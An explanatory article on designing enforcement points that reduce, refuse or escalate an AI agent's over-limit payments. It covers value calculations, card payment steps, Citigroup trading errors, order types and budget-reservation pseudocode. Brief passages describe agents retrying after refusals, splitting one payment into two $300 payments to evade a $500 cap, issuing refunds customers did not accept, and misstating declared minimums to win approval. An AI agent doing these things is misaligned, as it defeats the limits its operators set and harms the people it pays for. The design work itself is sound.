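# Reducing an AI agent's over-limit payments and resource requests to a permitted size

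## What reducing an over-limit request means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It might pay bills, issue refunds, rent computers or open files. The people who deploy an agent normally set limits on what it may do. An over-limit request is a proposed action that exceeds one of these limits, such as making too large a payment, renting too many machines or opening too many folders. The software that enforces the limit usually refuses the request or sends it to a person, but it can instead reduce the request, which means carrying out a smaller or narrower version of the same action.

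Suppose an agent pays a small company's supplier bills and has a limit of $500 per payment. A genuine invoice for $600 comes in. The company owes the money, and the agent asks to pay it.

### Where the decision happens

An enforcement point, software that checks each proposed action before it runs, sits between the agent and the tool that moves money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) places it in a gateway or proxy in front of the tool, so that every proposed action has to pass through it. In *AgentCap* (2026), the agent needs a signed, short-lived token for the action, and the gateway forwards the call only after verifying that token. Ordinary network controls are too coarse because they only determine which services the agent can reach. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*,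 point out that the question with an agent usually concerns the parameters of the call, such as the amount.

In the invoice case the requested amount is $600. The permitted amount, which is the most that the limits allow, is $500. The granted amount is whatever the enforcement point or a person finally approves. Subtract the granted amount from the requested amount and you have the remainder: $100 if the company pays $500, the full $600 if it pays nothing. (The permitted amount can be far lower than the headline limit. In one task of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, a $40,000 credit facility had only $7,686.22 left for paying suppliers.)

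The minimum acceptable amount is harder to find. It is the smallest grant that still makes the action worth carrying out, and the enforcement point should refuse the request if it can't grant that much. If the supplier accepts partial payments, the minimum might be $200. If the supplier ships only against full payment, the minimum is $600 and the payment is all-or-nothing. The enforcement point can't infer the minimum from the $500 limit, because the company set that limit, while the minimum depends on the deal with the supplier. The enforcement point may well have no information about that deal.

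A reduction therefore makes sense only if the minimum, m, is no higher than the permitted amount, p. The requested amount, r, is greater than p, and the grant, g, must satisfy m ≤ g ≤ p. If p is $500 and m is $200, any grant from $200 to $500 qualifies, but if m is $600, no grant does. Even when some grants qualify, the largest may not be the best. If the invoice covers a $350 item and a $250 item, and the supplier ships each as soon as the company has paid for it, a $350 grant pays for one whole item. Raising the grant to $500 gets the company nothing more until it pays the remaining $100.

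### Four responses to the same request

The enforcement point can refuse an over-limit payment, which leaves the supplier's invoice unpaid and gives the agent an error message. The agent's response to that error is less predictable than an employee's would be. Oswal and Cadeddu, writing about actions that a platform has not defined, say that a person reads the error and stops, while an agent may retry harder. They base this on design experience and have not measured it.

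One option is to pay $500 of the $600 bill. The supplier then has most of its money, the company's books show a partly paid invoice, and nobody is yet responsible for the remaining $100. The agent may also continue as though it had paid the whole amount, unless the response shows that the payment was reduced. Some policy engines can rewrite an amount like this, but many designs don't support it. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, allows each proposed call, denies it, or prompts a person. Darapaneni and colleagues use the same three outcomes under slightly different names.

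Escalation means asking a person, and the request waits until somebody decides. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents in office work, contains a case close to the invoice one. An accounts-payable supervisor tells the agent to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The first policy document the agent would open gives that limit as 100,000, but a later notice, in force for four days, cut it to 50,000. The correct response is to register the payment, leave it unapproved, and say that it exceeds the limit and must go to the finance manager. The whole 86,400 therefore waits, not just the 36,400 above the limit.

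Approving an over-limit request need not change the limit for later ones. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for delegating authority to agents, describes a $50,000 proposal to a new vendor that the agent cannot execute alone. A person's approval covers only that transaction, and the agent's next proposal is subject to the same $5,000 and $25,000 bounds. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval interfaces, the simplest ones offer only allow or deny, while the toolkit LangChain also lets the person edit the action's parameters first. Somebody who changes $600 to $500 on that screen also reduces the request, but does so deliberately and can phone the supplier beforehand.

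Finally, the enforcement point can send the request back with a reason and let the agent propose something else. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses such a loop, checking selected tool calls before they commit and returning feedback so the agent can revise them. The invoice stays unpaid in the meantime. A sensible agent would ask the supplier whether $500 now and $100 next month is acceptable, which is probably the most direct way to learn the minimum acceptable amount. A less sensible one would get around a $500 per-payment limit by proposing two payments of $300.

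### A limit, a ceiling and a reduction

People use "limit" for arrangements that work quite differently, and it helps to pull them apart before going further.

The simplest kind of limit blocks any request that exceeds it. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, adds each new amount to what the agent has already spent that day. If the sum exceeds the daily budget, the system blocks the request and doesn't issue the settlement token needed for payment. The daily budget is 100, so if an agent has spent 80, a request for 30 fails even though 20 remains. The paper represents each decision as either 0 or 1, with no value for approving part of a payment.

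A ceiling is set earlier, before anyone knows the price. Suppose a guest agrees that a hotel may charge up to $500, and the bill at checkout comes to $430. No request was reduced, because the hotel never asked for more than $430. The guest's agreement is a maximum-amount authorization, which is advance consent to any charge up to a stated figure. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lists several instruments that work this way, including single-use virtual cards and payment mandates with a maximum amount (a mandate is a signed record of what a user allows an agent to buy or pay). The provider has to keep the total charged, including fees and retries, within that maximum. Setting a ceiling does not itself move money. In an example from *TrustBound* (2026), an agent's task claims a $300 allowance from a $500 trip budget, and the paper calls the allowance "a cap, not a money transfer".

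A reduction starts with a specific, larger request. The agent asks to pay $600, and then someone or something else changes the amount to $500. The order matters because it affects who has consented to what. With a ceiling, the guest has agreed in advance to any price up to the maximum, and the hotel knows it. With a reduction, the supplier billed $600 and the agent asked to pay $600. The company allows payments of up to $500 in general, but that doesn't mean it has chosen to pay $500 toward this invoice.

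### What happens inside a card payment

Card payments have long allowed for differences between the expected and final amounts, and payments by agents use the same vocabulary. For debit cards in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines the issuer as the person (in practice usually a bank) that authorizes the use of the card, and the merchant as the person that accepts it as payment.

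If the company pays the $600 invoice by card, the supplier is the merchant. It sends a request for $600 to its own bank, the acquirer, which passes the request over the card network to the issuer. According to the Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2011), the issuer then checks, among other things, that the account has enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen. The issuer sends back an approval or a refusal, usually within seconds. This step is called authorization. An issuer can sometimes approve less than the merchant requested, say $500 of the $600, which card networks call partial authorization.

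An approval can place a hold on the money so that the cardholder cannot spend it elsewhere, and the merchant takes the money later by sending a capture. The payment company Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* says the hold usually lapses after seven days when a customer pays online by card. Hotels often place the hold before the guest arrives and capture at checkout. A merchant may capture less than the amount held. In Stripe's example it takes $7.50 out of $10.99, and the rest goes back to the customer automatically. Most payments allow only one capture, so the merchant cannot collect the difference later. A smaller capture is not a reduction in the sense used here, because the merchant itself decided to take less.

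Settlement moves money between the banks. The network adds up the day's transactions and works out what each bank owes or receives, and the acquirer credits the merchant, less its fees. Some debit systems combine the authorization and the later accounting message into one. The Federal Reserve observed in 2011 that these systems could not readily handle hotel stays and car rentals, where the exact amount is unknown at authorization.

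A reversal cancels an authorization before the merchant captures the money and releases the hold. Once the money has settled, returning it requires a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction and generally needs the merchant's cooperation. A $500 payment that turns out to be useless is therefore easy to undo before capture, but may take more work to undo after settlement.

The company with the invoice can use its enforcement point to reduce the amount of a bank transfer, because the company sends the transfer itself. In a card payment, the supplier starts the request and sets the amount. The enforcement point can cap what the card will pay, but the supplier's system will still request $600.

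### The case for reduction and the case against it

The main advantage of reducing an over-limit request is that work continues. An agent that asks for twelve machines and gets ten can often start the job, and a supplier who receives $500 may be willing to wait for the rest. The limit still holds because the company never pays more than $500 at a time.

Reduction also spares people interruptions. Darapaneni and colleagues applied their example policy to 84 combinations of seven types of action, six values, and two sources for the agent's instructions. The policy allows 7 combinations outright, denies 35, and sends 42, or half, to a person. These counts don't measure how often each combination would come up in a real company. Every payment that the policy does not deny goes to a person, because the policy treats payments as irreversible. The same book warns that review is a formality when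 people approve requests by reflex. If a control can safely shrink some requests by itself, reviewers have fewer left to look at and more reason to read them.

The objection is that the system then carries out an action nobody asked for. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that edit a program's actions as it runs, by stopping the program, suppressing an action or inserting one. Reducing a $600 payment to meet a $500 limit is a suppression plus an insertion. The paper requires such a monitor to be sound, meaning that every action it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any sequence of actions that already obeys the policy. The $500 payment is sound, and transparency doesn't apply because the $600 request broke the policy. The two requirements would also allow a payment of $1 or no payment at all.

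*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) shows that two monitors enforcing the same policy can respond very differently to a violation. In its example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. A customer takes one apple without paying, then pays for two more and takes them. One monitor issues a warning and then allows the two-apple purchase, while the other outputs nothing. The monitors give equivalent results on lawful purchases and differ only on forbidden inputs. An over-limit request is a forbidden input, so the rule "no payment above $500" does not determine whether the company should pay $500 on a $600 invoice. Whoever builds the control has to decide that separately.

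Some direct evidence that reducing a request can cause trouble comes from customer service. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests SKILDER, a system that gives each agent only the tools for its role. In one scenario, a first-line support agent may refund at most $500 per call and is supposed to escalate a larger refund. In 60 runs with SKILDER, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine the agent issued a $500 refund that the customer had not agreed to accept in place of the full sum. All nine runs count as failures in the test, although each refund was within the limit.

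The agents in that test chose the smaller refund themselves, without an enforcement point reducing it, so the test is not quite a trial of automatic reduction. The customer would have received the same $500 either way. Someone in favour of reduction could fairly reply that the amount was fine and only the customer's agreement was missing. This is close to the paper's position that blocking these refunds would take an extra rule, such as requiring a record that the customer had accepted the offer or that a manager had authorized it.

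## When a smaller action is worse than none

In the refund test, a customer who received $500 could still ask for the rest. Some other reduced payments leave the payer worse off than paying nothing would. Whether a reduction does this depends on how much the smaller action is worth to the person or company the agent works for.

### Comparing reduction with refusing and asking

Let V(x) be the value of carrying out the action at size x, minus its cost. If an agent spends $600 on something worth $750 to the user, V(600) is $150. The requested amount is still r, but the permitted amount is now c, for cap, because p is needed for a probability. V(0), the value of doing nothing, is often zero but can be negative, for example when an unpaid electricity bill brings a late fee.

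The enforcement point should reduce the request only if V(c) is greater than V(0) and also greater than the expected value of asking a person. Call that expected value A:

A = p × V(r) + (1 − p) × V(0) − k

Here p is the probability that somebody approves the full request in time, and k is the loss from asking, mostly the reviewer's attention and the delay. The formula assumes that nothing happens if approval doesn't come.

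Suppose an agent is booking a hotel room for $600. The room is worth $750 to the user, and the agent's limit is $500. The hotel wants full payment by this evening. If it receives only part, it cancels the booking, keeps $100 and returns the rest.

Reducing the payment to $500 therefore costs the user $100 and gets no room. Refusing the request leaves the user at $0. Asking costs $5 and has a 70% chance of getting the $600 approved in time, so its expected value is 0.7 × $150 − $5, or $100. Reducing is the worst of these choices, even though it keeps the agent within its limit and offers the hotel five-sixths of its price. Refusing would be better than asking only if the chance of approval were below about 3%.

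Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a similar comparison in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks of going ahead, asking the user and doing nothing to choose between them. The main uncertainty was what the user wanted. A payment control already has a specific request, but it usually lacks facts about the other party, such as the hotel's cancellation terms.

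The control also lacks the $750 figure, which is the user's own valuation and doesn't appear in any limit or invoice. Few controls could run the value test for every payment, so a builder will probably run it beforehand, with rough numbers, to decide which kinds of action a control may reduce.

### When part of the action is better than nothing

Reduction does have a large class of safe cases. Suppose V is concave, which means that each additional unit adds no more value than the one before it. Suppose also that V(0) is zero and that the full request has positive value. Any permitted amount c between 0 and r is then a weighted average of r and 0, with weight c/r on r. For a concave function, the value at a weighted average of two points is at least the weighted average of their values:

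V(c) ≥ (c/r) × V(r) + (1 − c/r) × V(0)

Since V(0) is zero, the last term disappears:

V(c) ≥ (c/r) × V(r)

The right-hand side is positive, so taking part of the action is better than taking none. On a graph of value against size, the curve lies on or above the straight line from the origin to the point for the full request.

Suppose an office orders twelve boxes of printer paper, which are worth $24 more to it than they cost, but the agent's limit covers only ten. If V is concave, ten boxes have a net value of at least 10/12 of $24, or $20. Asking a person to approve the full order costs $5, so the full order would yield only $19 even if approval were certain. The control can therefore order ten boxes without asking.

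That last step needs a separate check, because concavity shows only that doing part of the action is better than doing none. With a larger order, the missing boxes might easily be worth an interruption. If V(0) isn't zero, the same proof applies to the improvement over doing nothing, so V(c) − V(0) is at least c/r of V(r) − V(0). Paying part of an overdue bill can therefore make sense even when the company loses money whatever it does, provided the late charges fall steadily as it pays more.

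Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain. This design principle supports reduction in cases like this, but he also wanted to avoid actions that are hard to undo. When LookOut couldn't find an exact date and time in an email, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month and let the user carry on from there. The user could easily close that calendar page, but a payment to the hotel above would be hard to undo.

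### Fixed costs and thresholds

A fixed cost breaks concavity because the payer owes all of it on the first unit. Suppose each box of paper is worth $4 more to an office than its price, but the shop charges $24 for delivery. Buying twelve boxes leaves the office $24 ahead ($48 minus $24). Buying ten leaves it only $16 ahead, which is less than the $20 that concavity would guarantee. Six boxes break even, and five lose $4.

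Asking also looks better now, because with a 90% chance of approval its expected value is 0.9 × $24 − $5, or $16.60, slightly more than the ten boxes are worth. The order can still be divided, but the case for dividing it automatically is now marginal.

Thresholds cause bigger problems. The hotel booking is worth −$100 at $500, −$100 at $599 and $150 at $600. If V were concave, the $500 payment would be worth at least $125 to the user, so the straight-line estimate is $225 too high. Raising the limit from $500 to $590 would still leave the user with a $100 loss.

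Many actions fall between the paper and the hotel. A file download on a slow connection takes longer but still finishes, while a phone call breaks up once the connection drops below a certain speed. Video that adapts to the connection gets gradually blurrier until it is unwatchable. A computing job that stops early may leave usable partial results or nothing. For actions like these, a builder may be able to find a range where reduction is harmless without knowing how the action's value changes at every size.

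Thresholds also matter when several agents draw on one budget. Say three agents each need $400 for a ticket, and $1,000 remains. An equal reduction, though seemingly fair, divides the whole budget into shares of about $333, each too small to buy a ticket. Approving two requests in full and refusing the third buys two tickets and leaves $200.

### How a partial action does harm

Financial trading has many thresholds, because a trader's plan may work only at a certain size. Interactive Brokers' *Fill or Kill Orders* describes a trader who sees a brief opportunity in options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. The opportunity might require trading a minimum number of contracts. Buying fewer can leave the trader with a position that doesn't suit the plan and takes another trade to close.

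Extra fees can outweigh the benefit of sending a smaller payment now. CertFuel's *Order Types*, a study guide for securities exams, warns that filling an order in parts may lead to several commission charges. Similarly, if a company's bank charges $25 for each international transfer, sending $600 at once costs $25 in fees, but sending $500 now and $100 later costs $50. If the supplier would have waited a day for approval of the full amount, the company has paid the extra $25 for very little benefit.

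Reducing linked actions is more dangerous, because a control may reduce one action and leave the other unchanged. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes an example in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London trading firm. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its shares from another bank to Citigroup. The firm was supposed to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price, so that the orders would cancel out. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, and the exchange rejected both.

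The desk handling rejected orders noticed only the purchase. It split the purchase into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. Only the first reached the closing auction in time, and nobody saw the rejected sale until the auction was over. Citigroup therefore bought more than half of the intended shares, at whatever price the auction produced, and sold none. The purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

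After both orders were rejected in full, Citigroup had no unmatched purchase to lose money on. The loss came from resubmitting part of one side. A purchase and a sale of 2,000,000 shares each would have offset one another, so reducing linked actions can work if the control reduces them together. But Citigroup's monitoring system didn't link related orders, and the trader hadn't told the desk that these two were connected. In its review, the firm concluded that its software should have been able to split large trades to fit the exchange's limit.

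The same incident shows how a partial action can mislead other people. Half of a failed transaction had inflated that evening's closing price, which could have misled anyone who relied on it, though the PRA does not find that anyone did. With an ordinary invoice, the recipient may misread the payment itself. A supplier who receives $500 of a $600 invoice without an explanation could treat it as a deposit and start work, or assume that the customer disputes the remaining $100. The agent can add to the confusion if it later tries to pay the full amount.

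Part payment can also give a creditor more time to sue. In England and Wales, the *Limitation Act 1980* normally gives a supplier six years to sue over an unpaid invoice, and under section 29(5), any payment toward the debt restarts that period. Suppose a company disputes a £600 invoice that is nearly six years old. If its agent pays £500 to stay within a limit, the company loses that money and the supplier gets another six years to sue for the remaining £100. If the company pays nothing, the deadline soon passes, and if it pays the full £600, there is no debt left to sue over.

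However, part payment of rent or interest doesn't extend the time for claiming the rest then due, and a payment made after the deadline doesn't revive the claim. The Act also covers a payment by the debtor's agent, in the legal sense of a person acting on another's behalf. A company probably couldn't avoid the effect by pointing out that its software had sent the money.

Even a small payment can raise the question of whether the time limit for claiming a debt has restarted. Estates Gazette's *Bradford & Bingley plc v Ashcroft* describes a borrower whose house sold for less than he owed on it. He agreed to pay the lender £10 a month while maintaining that the sale price had been too low. After he stopped paying, the lender claimed the debt. His appeal concerned whether the claim was too late and whether his payments had restarted the time limit. The court dismissed it.

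Paying part of a bill may weaken a company's right to object to the rest. A recipient who accepts a smaller sum may also be accepting it in full settlement, especially if the parties already disagree about the amount. Both effects depend heavily on the contract and the country, so an enforcement point can't determine whether either applies by comparing a $600 request with a $500 limit. If a debt is old or disputed, it is sensible to send the request to someone who knows the history.

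### Citigroup's trading error of May 2022

In all of these examples, the request is assumed to be right except for its size. A request can also exceed a limit because somebody made a mistake, and reducing it may then only make the mistake smaller.

*Final Notice* (2024), from the UK regulator the Financial Conduct Authority, describes a trading error at Citigroup's London firm. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, which made the basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the size in a field that relied on a price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the intended amount.

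Citigroup's order system had soft blocks, which traders could override, and hard blocks, which they couldn't. The hard blocks stopped any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed 58 orders worth $248 billion from the basket of 349. The electronic trading system then rejected seven more, worth $7 billion, because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The rest went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in small pieces over the day.

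| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked before reaching the algorithm | $255 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

While the algorithm was selling, other controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader discovered the error and cancelled everything at 09:10, about fourteen minutes after placing the order. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the selling starting. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

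Both regulators criticised the lack of a hard limit on the basket's total value. According to the FCA, such a limit would have prevented the incident by cancelling every order in the basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The London desk got the same limit eleven days after the error. The FCA also found that a hard limit based on each stock's usual trading volume would have stopped all the orders. Citigroup already applied that kind of limit to orders on another route.

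The controls removed 57% of the mistaken basket before it reached the algorithm, but the remainder was still more than 3,000 times what the trader wanted. If London had had the $4 billion limit, and the system had reduced oversized baskets to that limit instead of rejecting them, it would have passed on a basket about 69 times the intended size. The concavity proof does not apply here because it assumes that the full request is worth something to the person behind it, and nobody at Citigroup wanted to sell $444 billion of shares. A request for a hundred times the limit is fairly good evidence of an error, and a control that reduces the request without alerting anyone hides that evidence.

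The case is weaker evidence about reduction in general. Each of Citigroup's controls accepted or rejected an order for a single stock, and the smaller basket was a side effect. Blocking part of the basket may well have caused less damage than letting all $444 billion through. The mistake was also human, and the final loss depended on how quickly the trader noticed it. Most importantly, the basket was wrong from the start, so the case doesn't show whether a company should pay $500 toward a genuine $600 invoice.

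The case does show how a person can approve a mistake. The trader received 711 warnings in one pop-up, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and could override all the soft ones at once. One warning concerned the value of the whole basket but gave no figure because of the missing market data. Another window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The formula for A treats every approval as correct. If reviewers sometimes approve mistakes, asking is worth less, and in a case like this it can be worth far less than refusing. A single question showing the total next to the limit would give a reviewer a better chance of catching the mistake than hundreds of separate warnings.

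### Letting the requester declare a minimum

If the trader had been able to mark the basket as all-or-nothing, the first hard block on any stock would have cancelled the whole order. Stock trading has long had instructions of this kind for individual orders. They deal with a shortage of buyers or sellers, not with spending limits, but in both cases the requester can get only a smaller quantity than they want.

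*Understanding Order Types*, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defines three common order instructions. A fill-or-kill order must execute immediately and in full, or the broker cancels it. An all-or-none order also requires the full quantity, but can stay open until that quantity is available. With an immediate-or-cancel order, the broker fills whatever part it can at once and cancels the rest. *Trading Terms*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, adds a minimum-quantity instruction, under which the investor trades only if at least a certain number of shares is available.

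Suppose an investor wants 600 shares and 500 are available at an acceptable price.

| Instruction | Shares bought now | What happens to the rest |
|---|---:|---|
| Fill-or-kill | 0 | The broker cancels the entire order |
| Immediate-or-cancel | 500 | The broker cancels the other 100 |
| All-or-none | 0 | The order for 600 stays open until it fills, expires or the investor cancels it |
| Minimum quantity of 200 | 500 | The order's other instructions decide |
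| Minimum quantity of 550 | 0 | The order's other instructions decide |

The minimum-quantity instruction applies most directly to an agent's request. If m is the minimum acceptable amount, the control grants c when c is at least m and otherwise grants nothing. For the hotel booking, m is $600 and c is $500, so the control pays nothing, though it can still send the $600 request to a person. For the paper order with the delivery charge, the control grants ten boxes if m is seven, the smallest order that gives the office a net benefit.

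A fill-or-kill order is the case where m equals r. An immediate-or-cancel order has practically no minimum, since the investor will take any quantity available. An all-or-none order also sets m equal to r but waits to be filled, which resembles holding the full request for approval. Cloud platforms offer something comparable when they accept a minimum and a maximum number of machines.

The rule adds only one number to the request, and the enforcement point doesn't have to estimate V. Some actions need more than one number, though. The earlier invoice for a $350 item and a $250 item needs a short list of acceptable amounts ($250, $350 and $600), from which the control chooses the most valuable one within the limit. Linked actions need a shared minimum. If the 2018 purchase and sale had each carried a minimum of 2,000,000 shares, the purchase would have met its minimum even without the sale.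 The request has to state that the purchase may go ahead only with a matching sale.

A declared minimum doesn't protect against a mistaken request either. An agent that adds three zeros to a payment by mistake and declares any amount acceptable will receive the whole permitted amount. A control can prevent this by rejecting requests above some multiple of the limit instead of reducing them. An agent that asks for $600 against a $500 limit has probably found a large invoice. If it asks for $600,000, someone should check the invoice before the agent pays any of it.

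### Who should set the minimum

The agent is the obvious candidate to set the minimum because it has read the task, the invoice and perhaps the supplier's terms. If the builder has to write a rule for every possible purchase, the control will fail whenever an agent does something new. Including a minimum in the request lets one enforcement point handle both hotels and printer paper without special knowledge of either.

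But the agent may get the minimum wrong. If a control had required a minimum in the refund test, the agents that paid $500 without the customer's agreement might well have stated $500 or less. An agent under pressure to complete its task has a reason to state a low minimum, since that gets more requests approved.

An agent can declare a minimum that is too low or too high, and the two errors have different consequences. If the hotel requires $600 and the agent declares a minimum of $400, the control pays $500 and the user loses $100. If the hotel would take $500 now and the rest at check-in, but the agent declares a minimum of $600, the control refuses a payment that would have gained the user $150. The user still has the money, though, and can try again if the room is still available. If the control sends the request to a person, the user may still get the $150 gain.

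A reasonable arrangement is to let the agent raise the minimum but not lower it below a floor from a more reliable source. The builder can set a floor for each tool, such as always requiring full payment for airline tickets, whatever the agent declares. The user can set a floor for a task ("book both rooms or neither"). A merchant can supply one through its checkout terms, but the control should read those terms directly and not rely on the agent's summary. The enforcement point then uses the highest of these figures.

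A floor that was right when the builder wrote it may become too high after a supplier changes its terms, and the control then blocks useful partial payments. Agents can also overstate their minimum. If all-or-nothing requests always go to a person while divisible ones get reduced, an agent may start declaring every request all-or-nothing to try to get the full amount. Reviewers would then have to review requests that the control could have reduced safely.

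### When nobody knows whether the action is divisible

Often none of these people has supplied a minimum. The safer default for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse is to treat the request as all-or-nothing, so the control grants none of it automatically and either refuses or asks. Stock orders generally have the opposite default. According to FINRA, a broker may fill only the available portion of an order unless the investor has chosen an instruction that rules this out. That default is easier to defend for shares because, unlike with the hotel booking, a partial result is usually still useful and the rest can be sought later. An investor who wanted 600 shares can use 500 and try to buy the other 100.

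The objection to an all-or-nothing default is that it causes too many refusals. Many suppliers accept part payment, and a company that refuses every $600 invoice because a few suppliers have strict terms will pay a lot of bills late. Sending all the invoices to reviewers takes up their time and encourages them to approve without thinking.

The hotel numbers give a sense of how certain a control needs to be. Let d be the probability that the hotel will take $500 now and let the guest pay the other $100 at check-in. If it does, the user gains $150. If it doesn't, the user loses $100. The expected value of paying $500 is then:

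150d − 100(1 − d) = 250d − 100

Paying $500 is better than refusing when d is above 40%. It is better than asking, which is worth $100, only when d is above 80%. A control that receives only the amount and the merchant's name has little basis for putting d that high.

If the hotel kept only $5 of an incomplete payment, paying $500 would beat refusing once d passed about 3%, but it would beat asking only once d passed about 68%. Refusing is therefore a poor default for actions that somebody can easily reverse, while asking can still be worthwhile if the full request is valuable and a person is likely to answer in time.

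The objection applies only to some tools, so a builder can check each tool once, when connecting it, and mark it as divisible if partial actions are useful and easy to undo. A tool for ordering office supplies would probably qualify, perhaps with a minimum order to cover delivery. Hotel bookings, old debts and linked trades would stay all-or-nothing until somebody supplied better information, some of which can come from past decisions. If reviewers keep cutting one supplier's invoices to $500 by hand and the supplier keeps accepting the money, the company has good reason to set a lower minimum for that supplier.

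## Calculating the largest permitted size

Once a builder has marked a tool as divisible, the enforcement point must calculate how much to grant. That amount is often less than the limit people remember, such as $500 per payment, because the monthly budget may have less than $500 left or the agent may have quoted a price without tax and delivery.

Suppose an agent asks to pay $600. The company allows $500 per payment and $2,000 per month. Payments totaling $1,480 have settled this month, and reservations take up another $160. A reservation is budget that the control has set aside for an approved payment that hasn't settled.

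### The calculation

The control first converts every amount to the same currency and unit. Many payment services take amounts in cents, so an agent that sends the number 600 for a $600 payment is requesting only $6. Whole cents are also safer to store than decimal fractions, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't always represent exactly. If the supplier bills in euros, the control needs an exchange rate and some margin, because the bank may convert the payment later at a worse rate. At $1.20 per euro, $360 buys €300, but with a 2% margin the control should allow only €294.11.

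Next, the control collects every limit that applies. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that takes limits from three places: the permissions delegated to the agent, rules signed by its owner, and the terms of the site where it acts. AgentBound checks all the constraints together and applies the most restrictive verdict. A reviewer's approval can satisfy a rule that requires review, but it can't raise a spending limit in the agent's permissions. AgentBound can only permit an action, send it for review or deny it, but the same principle works for reducing a request. Each limit sets a maximum, and the permitted amount is the smallest of them.

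The maximum under the per-payment cap is $500. For the monthly budget, the control subtracts settled payments and reservations:

$2,000 − $1,480 − $160 = $360

The permitted amount is therefore $360. If the control can't read one of the limits, perhaps because a database is down, it should grant nothing. If it couldn't read the $360 limit and used the smallest of the others, it would permit $500.

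The control then rounds down to a size the action can have, such as a whole cent or a whole machine. If the supplier ships a $350 item and a $250 item separately, the control rounds $360 down to $350. It compares the result with the minimum acceptable amount only after rounding. If there are no separate items and the minimum is $200, it grants $360 and leaves a remainder of $240. If the minimum is $400, it grants nothing and either refuses the request or sends it to a person for a decision.

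Finally, the control reserves the grant before any money moves. In pseudocode:

```
decide(request):
    r, m = requested and minimum amounts, in cents
    lock every budget that applies
        caps = every per-payment cap that applies
        left = limit - settled - reserved, for each budget
        p = round_down(smallest value in caps and left)

        if r <= p:        g = r
        else if m <= p:   g = p
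        else:             g = 0

        if g > 0: add g to "reserved" in each budget
    unlock
    return g              # 0 means refuse or escalate
```

For an all-or-nothing action, m equals r, so the second branch never applies. The minimum must be at least one cent so that the code grants nothing when the budget is overspent and p is negative. The check for requests many times over the limit must run before this code, which would otherwise pay $360 toward a mistaken request for $600,000.

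It is safer to calculate the permitted size in one place than to pass a request through a chain of controls, each with its own limit. A chain works if every control only sets a maximum, since caps of $500 and $360 reduce a larger payment to $360 in either order. It can fail if a control enforces something else. For example, if one control cuts an order to $360 to fit the budget and the next raises it to the supplier's $400 minimum, the order exceeds the budget. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), Pinisetty and Tripakis proved that combining separate monitors doesn't, in general, enforce all of their policies at once.

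### Fees, tax and whole units

The $360 is the most that may leave the company's account, so the goods have to cost less. Suppose there is a $12 delivery fee and 8% tax on the goods. If G is the price of the goods, then:

G + 0.08G + $12 ≤ $360

G ≤ ($360 − $12) / 1.08 = $322.22

The tax is $25.78 and the total is exactly $360. If the seller also taxes the delivery fee, the goods can cost at most $321.33.

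The minimum has to cover the same things as the limit. An agent that needs at least $350 worth of goods might declare a minimum of $350, which is below the $360 limit. But the limit includes tax and delivery, which would bring the cost of those goods to $390, so the control should refuse the payment.

The result can also change if the goods are sold only in whole units. If they cost $50 each, $322.22 buys six for $300, and the total is $336. The control should reserve $336 and leave the remaining $24 available. It should also check the seller's final total before paying, because sellers round tax in different ways. On ten items at $1.19, 8% tax is 95 cents if the seller rounds it once for the whole order, but $1 if the seller rounds it for each item.

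### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose two agents each request $600 at almost the same time. Two copies of the enforcement point each read a remaining budget of $360 and approve that amount. Each check was correct when it ran, but together the agents spend $720. Once the earlier reservations settle too, the month's total is $2,360.

Reserving the money prevents this if the control checks the budget and makes the reservation atomically, meaning that no other request can read or change the budget in between. The first request then reserves $360, which leaves nothing for the second. The pseudocode uses a lock to make these steps atomic. A database can instead use a single conditional update that adds $360 to the reserved total only if settled and reserved spending would stay within $2,000. If the update fails, the control reads the budget again and recalculates the permitted amount.

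The control should unlock the budget as soon as it has made the reservation, so that other requests don't have to wait while a bank processes the payment. When the payment settles, the control moves the amount charged from reserved to settled in one step and releases the rest. If the bank refuses the payment, the control releases the whole reservation. If the request times out, the payment may still have gone through, so the control should keep the reservation until it confirms the outcome.

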